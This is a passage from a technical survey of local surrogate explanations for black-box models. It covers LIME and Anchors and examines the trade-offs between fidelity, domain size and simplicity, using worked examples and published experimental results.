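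Around each point, Burger drew 3,000 perturbations from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Burger used them to fit a logistic surrogate, which can draw only a straight border between the classes, and tested it on another 4,500 perturbations from the same distribution. The table gives averages over the 50 points.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
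|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the explained points, disagreement was about twice its overall level, and skill was about a third of its overall value of 0.742. At the points themselves, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate's estimate differed from it by 0.19 on average. A reader who saw only the overall skill would think the surrogate much more accurate around these points than it was.

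The overall score hides this because few of the test inputs lie near the point. With a two-dimensional Gaussian of this width, the share of perturbations within a distance r of the centre is 1 − exp(−r²/2). For r = 0.3 that is 4.4%, close to the 4.3% in Burger's samples. Over three quarters of the test inputs came from the outer region, so it dominated the average. With ten features instead of two and the same kind of sampling, only about 1.5 perturbations in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the point, and a test set of ordinary size would contain none.

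The surrogate probably did worse near the centre because the network's probabilities change quickly across a curved border that a straight line cannot follow. Farther out, most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so they are easier to match. The result does not depend on how Burger trained the surrogate. Fitting it to the network's probabilities instead of its class decisions gave a disagreement of 0.1093 in the inner region.

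The inner skill of 0.258 is, if anything, too high. Burger's reference was a constant equal to the network's average over all the fitting perturbations. The average within each region would have been a stronger baseline there, so using it could only have lowered the score. However, every explained point lay on the border, and the gap may be smaller for cases deep inside a class. Borderline applicants still have good reason to want an accurate explanation, because a small change would alter the decision.

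Burger recommends scoring a surrogate at the explained case, near it and across the whole neighbourhood, on inputs not used for fitting. Burger argues that no single score is good enough for every purpose, because the acceptable error depends on what is at stake.

### Perturbations that do not resemble real inputs

Analysts use perturbations because they can make as many as they like, but many describe people who could not exist. Burger tested this on the Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, using age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 perturbations with each of three procedures and counted those with physically impossible values, such as a negative age or a working week of more than 168 hours.

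Adding independent Gaussian noise to each feature broke at least one constraint in 72.86% of perturbations. A generator that preserved the correlations between features broke at least one in 73.20%. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. Most people in the data have neither, so noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one of the two negative 75% of the time. Preserving correlations does not help because a Gaussian centred on zero still puts half its values below zero. The third procedure, which resampled real records from each person's 150 nearest neighbours, broke no constraints.

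These rates depend heavily on the features. When Burger used LIME's own generator on six features that did not include capital gains or losses, only 0.2% of perturbations were physically impossible. But a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of the perturbations, compared with 10.1% of real records. A perturbation can satisfy every constraint and still combine values that rarely occur together.

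Independent noise is especially likely to produce odd combinations when features are strongly correlated. In a breast cancer data set, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. Burger's detector flagged 66.4% of perturbations that altered the two independently and 11.7% of those that preserved their correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly related, it flagged about 7% of perturbations with either method.

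Deleting words from text has a similar effect. In an example from *LIME-LLM* (2026), "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad". Akhavan Rahnama and Boström compared LIME's altered versions of 717 newsgroup posts with real posts on similar subjects. With samples of 20 or more, a statistical test found a difference for all 717. Larger samples let such a test detect smaller differences, so some of these differences may have been minor. But with samples of 20, the black box's outputs also differed detectably for 72% of the posts.

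Such inputs weaken a fidelity score because the black box learned nothing about them in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes its behaviour on them as extrapolation, and cites work by Hooker and colleagues in which an explanation's apparent faithfulness could be due entirely to the model breaking down on unrealistic inputs. If an analyst fits and tests a surrogate on the same unrealistic inputs, a high score may mostly reflect how f treats applicants unlike any real ones. One remedy is to generate perturbations with a second model trained to imitate real inputs, but that model also needs checking.

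Burger points out that unrealistic perturbations do not by themselves make a surrogate inaccurate, and an engineer testing how a system copes with strange inputs needs them. The choice of perturbations should depend on the question being asked. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) goes further and argues that how an analyst generates the neighbourhood determines what the explanation means.

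### Stability and accuracy

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the analyst repeats the procedure or alters it slightly. High fidelity does not guarantee this, because two surrogates can have almost the same outputs but different coefficients.

In Burger's last experiment, the black box was a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) trained on six features of the Adult data. For each of 250 people, Burger built a neighbourhood from real records and fitted a linear surrogate by LIME's procedure. Burger then shuffled the values of some or all of the features among the records in the neighbourhood, which broke the relationships between features, and refitted the surrogate. Mean squared disagreement on held-out neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but shuffling all the features changed which feature had the largest coefficient for 20.4% of people.

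Some of that instability is sampling noise, since drawing a fresh neighbourhood without shuffling changed the top feature for 8% of people. Using LIME's own generator changed it for 90%, but disagreement also rose to 0.0172, so in that comparison the problem did show up in the fidelity score.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a similar pattern after replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin and leaving the random forest unchanged. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545. With three bins of equal width, LIME's coefficient for age moved about three times as far as it did when Patel reran LIME on the original data. But in four of the six ways of binning, the coefficient moved no farther than it would have in a rerun. An analyst therefore needs to rerun the method before attributing a change in an explanation to something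 other than chance.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions much more closely than it matches real outcomes. In Eshbaugh's data on medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 with the neural network's predictions but only 0.67 with people's actual costs. The network itself had an R² of 0.87 with actual costs, and an ordinary linear model had 0.78.

### Matching outputs with the wrong features

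A surrogate can also agree with the black box while using a feature that the black box ignores. Suppose f(x) = x1, and a second feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.95 with x1. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear surrogate that uses only x2 is

g(x) = 0.95 × x2

The mean squared disagreement between g and f is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The variance of f is 1, so R² is 0.9025. The fit is close, but g uses the wrong feature. If x2 rises by one unit and x1 stays the same, g rises by 0.95 and f does not change. A high-fidelity surrogate can therefore fail to show that a black box relies on a protected feature, such as race or sex.

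If the fitting procedure had both features, it would choose x1 and match f exactly. The error arises when x1 is missing from the surrogate's list of features, perhaps because the analyst thought x2 would be more familiar to her readers. Choosing features for their familiarity can therefore make an explanation false when the black box is fixed.

The analyst can expose the error by testing g on inputs in which x1 and x2 vary independently. Disagreement then rises to 1 + 0.95² = 1.9025, and R² falls from 0.90 to −0.90. But these inputs are unrealistic in the same way as Burger's independently altered radii and perimeters. With realistic inputs, the analyst may be unable to tell which of two correlated features f uses, and inputs that separate the features may be unlike the data f was trained on. An analyst who wants to know both how f treats likely applicants and which features it depends on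 should test g on both kinds of input and report the results separately.

Correlations can also change without anyone perturbing the data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that models with similar predictions on one set of inputs can diverge on another. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) measured how much this matters for surrogates by building explanations of a neural network from one group's records, such as bail decisions in one US state, and testing them on another group's.

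| Method | Matching labels, original state | Matching labels, other state |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% | 64% |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 76% | 66% |
| MUSE (one set of rules for all cases) | 75% | 59% |

Across this and two other data sets, on school graduation and diabetes, fidelity fell by 12% to 23% of its original value. MUSE's fidelity fell the most on all three. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that this is because MUSE relies only on the original records, while LIME and SHAP also use perturbations. If so, perturbations, even when many are unrealistic, give some protection against mistaking one correlated feature for another.

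Their own method fits the surrogate to the worst case over small changes in a few features, which gives a guarantee about individual features that ordinary fidelity lacks. If the average absolute disagreement between g and f is at most ε, even after the worst allowed change to each input, then an allowed change in any one feature alters g and f by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average, because the disagreement is at most ε both before and after the change. The surrogate in the example above could not meet this condition with a small ε if the allowed changes were sizeable. In the experiments, fidelity fell by no more than about 7%, although the simplest version, a single logistic regression, matched the network on only 61% of the original bail cases.

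Some researchers directly measure how well the surrogate's features match those f uses. *s-LIME* (2022) describes two such scores for cases where the features f uses are known. Recall is the share of those features that the surrogate includes, and precision is the share of the surrogate's features that f uses. The surrogate based on x2 scores zero on both, despite its R² of 0.90. Analysts can rarely calculate these scores for a real black box, because they seldom know which features it uses.

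Researchers can measure fidelity by removing part of an input and comparing how the surrogate and the original model respond. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven language models, treating each as a possible surrogate for the others. These surrogates are not simple models, but they too can match another model's answers more closely than its responses to deletions. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the median squared correlation between two models' confidence in "yes" was 0.718. The median was 0.451 for the effect of deleting a sentence and 0.168 for the effect of deleting a single word.

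This gap exists partly because the confidence figure includes agreement on whether the answer is yes or no. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median was 0.498 for confidence and 0.428 for the effect of deleting a sentence. Among questions whose correct answer was "no", the deletion figure was slightly higher. Agreement on outputs therefore overstated agreement on reasons most when Chlenski and colleagues pooled easy distinctions with fine ones, much as the outer region made the surrogates in Burger's experiment look better.

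## Domain size and its effect on the other two

A simpler surrogate can usually reach the same fidelity on a smaller domain, but it applies to fewer people and can be used to answer fewer of their questions.

### Ways to state a domain

The table shows six ways to describe a domain, using the refused applicant who rents, earns £31,000 and owes £6,000.

| Form | Inputs it includes | Loan example |
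|---|---|---|
| Ball | Those within a distance r of the explained case | Applicants who differ only slightly from her overall |
| Box | Those with each feature inside a set range | Income of £28,000 to £36,000 and debt of £3,000 to £9,000 |
| Rule | Those that meet a condition | Renters with no missed payments |
| Weighting kernel | All inputs, but nearer ones count for more | All applicants, weighted by their similarity to her |
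| Subgroup | Those that share a pattern | Applicants whose decisions depend mostly on debt |
| Data distribution | Those that a stated source produces | People who will apply next year |

To define the domain as a ball, the analyst has to put all the features on a common scale, which means deciding how many pounds of income count as much as one missed payment. A box or a rule avoids this because it treats each feature separately. A kernel, which LIME uses, has no edge, so a reader can't tell whether an applicant is inside the domain.

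In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) describe a domain as a probability distribution of perturbations around the explained case. They show that eight popular methods fit linear surrogates, but over different distributions or with different measures of error. For example, SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature, Integrated Gradients scales all features together towards zero, and LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, so Shapley values have such a neighbourhood too, although Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg could not identify a region for them. The two views are compatible because a collection of artificial inputs with some features switched off is a neighbourhood in Han and colleagues' sense, but may not contain any real applicants.

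Even a global surrogate needs a stated domain. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines a global explanation over a task-relevant region, such as the inputs on which people intend to use the model. For the lender, this region would exclude 200-year-old applicants, so errors on them would not count against the surrogate.

The applicant also has to read the description of the domain. "Renters who earn between £28,000 and £36,000" is short because it leaves out the lender's other 38 features. A domain that set a range for all 40 would be harder to follow than most surrogates.

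### Radius and share of the data

Analysts measure domain size either by distance or by the share of inputs that fall inside the domain. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) give the radius of a ball as a percentage of the greatest distance between the explained case and any other record. This allows rough comparisons between data sets, but one extreme record, such as a millionaire applying for a small loan, can make the same percentage represent a much larger radius for every other case.

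Describing a domain by its radius can also make it seem much larger than it is. If the features are independent and evenly spread, a box that covers half the range of each one contains 25% of inputs with two features, about 0.1% with ten, and less than one in a trillion with forty. The decline is less steep for real features because they are correlated, but a domain that restricts every feature is still usually tiny. A box that restricts only three of the forty features to half their range contains 12.5% of inputs, so a domain with a short description also tends to be larger.

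The share of data is easier to interpret, since a local mass of 6% means the explanation covers 6 in every 100 applicants. But it depends on who applies. If the lender starts advertising to students, the share of applicants in the domain will change even though the rule, the domain's boundaries and f stay the same.

### Why a larger domain is useful

An explanation with a larger domain applies to more people. The analyst's debt rule covers 60 of the 1,000 applicants in the file. If every local rule had a separate domain of that size, an auditor would need at least 17 rules to cover everyone. Each might be short, but together they would be harder to understand than one moderately complicated global surrogate. Reusing local explanations for other cases can reduce the number needed. In *ExplainReduce*, sets of as few as five local models, chosen from 500, came close to or exceeded the fidelity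 of all 500 on a selection of data sets. Many of the 500 must have been nearly redundant, so their useful domains were wider than the single cases they were built to explain.

A larger domain also lets people answer more "what if" questions. The refused applicant can use the debt rule to work out that she would probably have been approved if she had owed £3,500. She can't use it to see what would happen if she earned £45,000 or bought a home, because either change would take her outside the domain. A domain that suits her should include the changes she might actually make, even if few existing applicants resemble her after those changes.

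The last benefit is that outsiders can check the explanation. An auditor who cannot query f has to rely on real cases that fall inside the domain. The debt rule matched 57 of 60, which is statistically compatible with a true fidelity of about 86% to 99%. That range doesn't account for the analyst having picked the rule because it fitted those 60. If the domain held only six applicants and the rule matched all of them, the true fidelity could be as low as 54%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditors in this position need more cases as domains shrink. The lender's own analyst can instead query f on as many inputs inside the domain as she likes.

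Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat local mass as a property of an explanation rather than a measure of its quality, because they find it unclear what the ideal mass would be. However, when two explanations are equally faithful and simple, an analyst can still prefer the one with the larger domain. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) recommend this in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, on the grounds that it is more general.

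### A worked example

Suppose a black box has two features and one interaction:

f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2 + 2x1x2

The explained case is at (0, 0). The domain is a square that extends a distance r from the case in each direction, with inputs spread evenly over it. Each feature then has a variance of r²/3. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of f = 3r² + r²/3 + 4r⁴/9

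The best surrogate that uses one feature is 3x1, and the best that uses both features without an interaction is 3x1 + x2. To find R² for each, divide the variance it captures by the variance of f and cancel r²:

R² (one feature) = 3 / (10/3 + 4r²/9)

R² (two features, no interaction) = (10/3) / (10/3 + 4r²/9)

A surrogate that includes the interaction as well is identical to f, so its R² is always 1.

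| Half-width r | One feature | Two features, no interaction | Two features with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.968 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.882 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.455 | 1 |

Fidelity falls down each column as the domain grows, and rises across each row as the surrogate becomes more complicated. If the analyst needs an R² of at least 0.85, one feature is enough up to an r of about 0.66, and two features without an interaction are enough up to about 1.15. Adding the second feature therefore triples the area the surrogate can cover. For larger domains, the surrogate needs an interaction.

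Interactions matter less on small domains because they multiply two small numbers. At the point (0.1, 0.1), the three terms of f contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. At (3, 3), they contribute 9, 3 and 18, so the interaction goes from the smallest term to the largest.

Shrinking the domain can't raise the R² of the one-feature surrogate above 0.9, because x2 still accounts for a tenth of f's variance on even the smallest square. An analyst who needs an R² of 0.95 has to use both features. If she instead sets a limit on mean squared disagreement, she can always meet it by shrinking the domain, because the one-feature surrogate's disagreement is r²/3 + 4r⁴/9, which falls from 39 at r = 3 to 0.11 at r = 0.5 and approaches zero as r does. Whether a domain is small enough can therefore depend on the choice of fidelity measure.

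The result also depends on how simplicity is measured. If the measure is the number of terms, and any two are allowed, the surrogate can be 3x1 + 2x1x2, which has an R² of at least 0.9 on a square of any size. At r = 3, its R² is 0.955, compared with 0.455 for 3x1 + x2. Both surrogates have two terms, but readers of 3x1 + 2x1x2 have to follow an interaction.

The domain's centre also matters. Around (0, 0), raising x1 by one unit raises f by 3 on average. Around (0, −2), it lowers f by 1 on average, because 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1. The best surrogate without an interaction therefore slopes up in x1 on every square centred on (0, 0) and down on every square centred on (0, −2).

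### What happens when researchers shrink the domain

Poyiadzi and colleagues studied all three quantities together. They argue that moving from a global to a local surrogate improves the Pareto frontier between fidelity and complexity, so an analyst can get better fidelity from an equally complex surrogate or the same fidelity from a simpler one. In their experiments, the domain was a ball around the explained case. For each radius, they drew points at random from the ball, usually 2,000, labelled them with the black box and fitted a new surrogate.

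Their first black box was a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents of points, and the surrogates were logistic regressions. As the radius shrank, the surrogates matched the network more closely, until their fidelity and coefficients almost stopped changing. The coefficient of the first feature was positive for the largest of the four balls and negative for the smaller ones. To check how much of this was due to chance, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a new sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell and varied slightly more, and one coefficient again changed from negative to positive.

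They then used decision trees to explain a network trained on data arranged in circles. With no limit on tree size, the trees agreed well with the network at each radius and became smaller as the domain shrank.

The third experiment used a diabetes data set, with the outcome split at its median to make a yes-or-no task. The surrogates were logistic regressions fitted with the lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty step by step gives a "lasso path", a series of surrogates with more and more features. Across several radii, the paths for smaller domains generally had higher accuracy, and their early stages used fewer features.

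These results match the worked example, but the data sets are small illustrations, and two of the three have only two features. The researchers show the pattern in graphs but don't estimate how much fidelity an analyst gains by shrinking the domain by a given amount. They also acknowledge that a ball is a generic choice of domain and that data with many features would need larger samples.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) ran a test with more features in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. They converted each data set into yes-or-no features and perturbed the explained case by flipping each feature with a fixed probability. This probability was 50% at the widest setting and about 15% at the narrowest. The Adult census data had 42 such features, so a typical perturbation differed from the explained case on about 21 features at the widest setting and about 6 at the narrowest.

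Their measure of error is related to fidelity but focuses on the explained case. They take perturbations to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives the case, and measure how far the black box's outputs for those perturbations differ from its output for the case. For a classifier, this is the share of those perturbations that the black box puts in the other class. With surrogates limited to five coefficients, narrowing the domain cut the error by a factor of about three on Adult and about 1.7 on data about Californian housing and student performance. At an intermediate domain size, the error also fell steadily as the limit rose from one coefficient to eight. Each result is an average over only ten explained cases per data set.

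The exception was COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, where narrowing the domain did not help. Koriche and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS network had little local structure to capture, because it predicted the real outcomes worse than any other network in the study. This explanation is weak, since a model can predict badly and still be easy to explain, as a network that always gave the same answer would be.

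Shrinking the domain doesn't necessarily improve average fidelity. Suppose f approves everyone outside a narrow band of incomes and decides erratically inside it. "Approve everyone" might match f for 95% of all applicants, but no short rule would do nearly as well inside the band. Shrinking the domain is certain not to reduce fidelity only if the analyst judges a surrogate by its largest error, because she can then keep the surrogate she had for the larger domain, and its largest error can't be bigger on a subset of the same inputs.

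If she states a smaller domain, it also matters whether she refits the surrogate. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* points out that a surrogate with a low overall error may still do badly in a small region around the explained case, so without refitting she may leave the reader with the part where the surrogate fits worst. Refitting may also fail on very small domains, since the experiments in *s-LIME* suggest that LIME can produce unfaithful or even empty explanations when its kernel is very narrow.

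### The position and shape of the domain

Laugel and colleagues argue that the explained case may be the wrong place to centre a domain. If f approves everyone similar to an applicant, a small ball around her contains only approvals and doesn't show what would lead to a refusal. Their method finds the nearest input that f classifies differently and fits a linear surrogate to points in a ball around that input. They compared this method with LIME at its default settings and LIME with a narrower kernel. They scored all three on small balls around the explained cases, with 1 as a perfect score.

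| Data set | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Ball centred on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the crescents, a narrower kernel produced most of the improvement. On the other four data sets it made little difference, while the new method did much better. Some of the new method's advantage may come from its sampling, because it draws all its points from inside the ball, while LIME draws them from the whole data set and gives distant points less weight.

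The shape of the domain can matter even more than its position. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study functions that switch between formulas in *Regional Explanations*. In a simplified version of their example, f equals x1 + x2 when a fifth feature, s, is negative and x3 + x4 when s is positive, and all five features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The best additive surrogate for all inputs gives each of the first four features a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of only 0.5. Limiting the domain to inputs with negative s excludes half the inputs, but x1 + x2 is then a perfect surrogate and uses two features instead of four.

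A box centred on zero would not have achieved this at any size, because half of it lies on each side of the switch, which keeps the R² of the best additive surrogate at 0.5.

Amoukou and Brunel find useful regions by grouping records according to which features matter for them, then measure each feature's importance within each group. Their method produces importance scores instead of surrogates, but they point out that an analyst could also fit a linear model in each region. Records in the same group may be far apart in the input space, so the region can be hard to describe.

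### Opposite answers at different scales

Changing the size of a domain can reverse an explanation. Take a black box with one feature, f(x) = x³ − x, and fit a straight line by least squares to inputs spread evenly between −r and r. The slope of the line is the average of x × f(x) divided by the average of x², which works out as

slope = 3r²/5 − 1

| r | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
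| 1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.78 |

A reader would conclude from the first line that raising x lowers the output, and from the third that raising x increases it, yet both lines fit reasonably well. On a domain between these two, the best line is flat, so x appears not to matter. An R² near zero indicates that this flat line is useless, but a reader who sees only the weight would miss that.

The curve in Wachter and colleagues' appendix behaves similarly, and they use it to test whether a surrogate can help someone change a decision. In their example, a person wants to lower her score to −10 or below. The line that describes the curve exactly at her position predicts a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two other lines predict a score of 0 at every input. A fourth, which slopes the opposite way from the first, predicts −10 near an input of 0.9, where the curve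 has a local peak. The correct answer is an input of 2.15, which none of the four lines gives.

This test is partly unfair, since the first line describes the curve only very near the person's position, and a reader who knew that would not use it at −2.5. But the example shows that a perfect fit around a case can be useless for deciding what to change. Wachter and colleagues prefer a counterfactual, which states what input would have produced the desired result. They acknowledge that a counterfactual serves a different purpose and would not help someone who wanted to know the local trend.

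Reversals also happen with realistic data. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on a German credit data set with 1,000 records and 20 features, and explained its predictions with LIME. When they halved LIME's kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these changes may be noise, because LIME's coefficients vary between runs even at the same width, and a coefficient close to zero can easily change sign. Still, a setting that an applicant never sees could determine whether she is told that a feature counted for or against her.

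### Whether any scale is the right one

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no explanation is best for every neighbourhood unless the black box is simple enough to serve as its own surrogate. If no simple surrogate fits the black box everywhere, each one must fail badly on some input, and the failure will show in a neighbourhood that contains that input. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood.

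Even given the theorem, some neighbourhoods are better than others. Wachter and colleagues think the ideal scale depends on what the explanation is for, and the purpose often rules out most of the options. An applicant who could realistically pay off £2,000 of debt needs a domain that extends at least that far. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats renters needs one that includes all renters. Occasionally f has a natural boundary, such as the switch in Amoukou and Brunel's example. But many explanations go to people whose purpose the lender doesn't know, and most black boxes don't have such clean boundaries.

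Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore propose that analysts stop looking for a single right scale and show surrogates for a range of them. A reader could see how the coefficients and the fidelity change as the domain grows, with bands showing how much each varies by chance. This would also make it harder for a lender to choose the radius that gives the most flattering explanation.

However, a range of surrogates is much harder to read than one, which defeats some of the purpose of a sparse explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues did not test their proposal on readers. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiment on films, people who saw how many films each rule covered seemed to ignore the number, so an applicant might get little from a graph of coefficients against radius.

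A simpler option is for the analyst to examine the whole range herself and report one surrogate, on the largest domain where it meets a stated standard. For f(x) = x³ − x, if she requires an R² of at least 0.85, she can report that the output falls as x rises for inputs between about −0.9 and 0.9. The upward-sloping lines never meet that standard, because their R² stays below 0.84 however wide the domain is. If she accepted 0.75 instead, some upward-sloping lines would also qualify, and she would have to report that the trend reverses on wider domains.

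## How explanation methods set the balance

One approach is to set a fidelity standard and report the surrogate on the largest domain where it meets that standard. Most published methods make a different choice about which quantities to fix and which to optimise, and their explanations tend to fail on whichever quantity they neither fix nor optimise.

### LIME

LIME fixes the number of features in the surrogate, then makes the surrogate as faithful as it can near the explained case. For tabular data, it works roughly as follows, according to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*:

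1. Divide each feature into four bands, each holding a quarter of the records.
2. Generate thousands of artificial applicants with values from randomly chosen bands, and get f's output for each.
3. Replace each artificial applicant's values with yes-or-no answers. Is her income in the same band as the real applicant's? Is her debt?
4. Weight each artificial applicant by exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is her distance from the real one and ν is the kernel width. An artificial applicant at distance ν gets a weight of 61%, and one at twice that distance gets 14%.
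5. Fit a linear surrogate to the weighted answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the surrogate sparse by selecting K features with the lasso and then fitting the weights by least squares. Their complexity term is zero for up to K features and infinite for more, so K is a hard cap that the analyst sets in advance.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to judge any product review. With explanations capped at K = 10 words, LIME included over 90% of the words the models used. This was an easy test, because each explanation had room for every word the model used. If a model depends on forty features, a ten-feature surrogate can include at most a quarter of them.

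Short explanations can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow simply because they saw the photographs twice.

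LIME's objective doesn't specify how to choose the kernel width. *s-LIME* points out that the default of 0.75 was given without justification, and changing it to 100 reordered the features in an explanation of a wine classifier. Papers also differ on the default, which Garreau and von Luxburg give as 0.75 times the number of features.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a poor width can make LIME give a relevant feature a coefficient of zero. They used the function f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight other features that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although both affect f equally strongly. At a width of 0.53, x2's coefficient fell to zero while x1's was still nonzero.

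The cause is the conversion into bands. When f is linear, their formula for a feature's coefficient amounts to

coefficient = (the feature's weight in f) × (its weighted average inside the case's band − its weighted average outside)

Suppose f adds one point for each standard deviation of income, and incomes follow a bell curve. An applicant earns 0.43 standard deviations more than average, which puts her in the third band, between 0 and 0.67. Her income's coefficient depends on the width:

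| Kernel width | Coefficient for income |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.15 |

Because the applicant's income is closer to the top of her band than to the bottom, narrowing the kernel shifts the weight outside the band toward artificial applicants who earn more than she does. At a kernel width of 0.53, the weighted average income outside the band equals the average inside it, so income seems irrelevant. At 0.3, the average outside is higher, so her income seems to count against her, even though f increases with income at every level.

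*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) later found that this result depends on Garreau and von Luxburg's simplification of drawing the values in every band from the same bell curve. If each band has its own average and spread, the width can no longer cancel a coefficient when f is linear, but the number of bands, another arbitrary setting, can. In an example with ten features, going from four bands to five brought every coefficient close to zero. The formula would give this result for a case in the middle of the range, because the middle band of five has the same average as the other four combined if the feature is symmetric.

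Converting values into bands also discards information, so LIME's surrogate generally differs from f at the explained case, even when f is linear. Han and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't hold back any perturbations for testing, so a surrogate can overfit the ones used to build it.

### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't indicate which other cases it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a film review containing the words "not bad". LIME correctly gives "not" a positive weight there, but a reader who assumes the same weight in "not good" will predict the model's answer incorrectly.

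Their alternative is a rule, called an anchor, that is sufficient for the model's output. For the refused loan applicant, it might be "rents and owes more than £4,000". Here R is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and g is the constant "refuse". The surrogate is as simple as possible, and all the complexity is in the description of the domain.

The method fixes a minimum fidelity, called precision. It must establish with high confidence that f gives the same output as for the explained case on at least 95% of the perturbations that satisfy the rule. Among rules that meet this requirement, it looks for the one with the widest coverage, the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule. It does not fix the rule's length.

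The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it queries f on perturbations that satisfy the candidate rules, using most queries on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart, and keeps the ten most precise rules. Of the rules that reach 95% precision, it returns the one with the widest coverage. If f approved 96% of all perturbations, the empty rule would qualify as an anchor for any approval, and the applicant would learn nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their tabular models on balanced data, which avoids this problem.

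They measured how well simulated users could predict a model on new cases. The table gives their results for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The last column shows how many cases LIME covered if its users answered only when the surrogate's confidence was high enough for their precision to match that of the anchors' users.

| Data set | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | LIME precision, applied to all cases | LIME coverage at the anchors' precision |
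|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 96.2% | 9.7% | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| Reoffending | 94.8% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| Lending | 99.3% | 28.4% | 79.9% | 9.1% |

Anchors are precise, but each one covers few cases. At equal precision, LIME covered more cases than anchors on the Adult dataset and fewer on the other two. The comparison favors LIME because its confidence cut-off was set using the test answers, which a real user wouldn't have.

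In a study with 26 students, the main benefit of anchors was that people knew when not to answer. After one explanation of the Adult model, students given an anchor made predictions for 43% of new cases and got all of them right. Students given a LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of new cases, got 68% of those predictions right, and took about twice as long over each one. After a second explanation, precision was about the same in both groups (87% with anchors and 90% with LIME), so the precision advantage of anchors on that data set may not be robust.

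*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, named coverage, precision and effort as properties of an explanation, a year before Wachter and colleagues described the three-way trade-off. These properties are close to domain size, fidelity and comprehensibility, respectively. The paper defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model, and precision as how often they are right.

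The length of the rule isn't fixed, so it can become very long for borderline cases. The model gave one man in the Adult data a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country, so it covered few people besides him. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

Two anchors can also apply to the same person and give opposite predictions, because each may be wrong for up to 5% of the inputs it covers. The method requires cutting continuous features into bands, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that this can create arbitrary thresholds. The £4,000 in an applicant's anchor might be the edge of a band and have no special role in f.

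### Certifying a finished explanation

Ecertify does not build a surrogate. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, designed it to take an explanation from any other method and find out how far it holds. The surrogate is therefore fixed, and so is a minimum fidelity, θ. The method maximises the half-width w of a box centred on the explained case x0:

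maximise w, subject to 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ θ for every x within w of x0 on every feature

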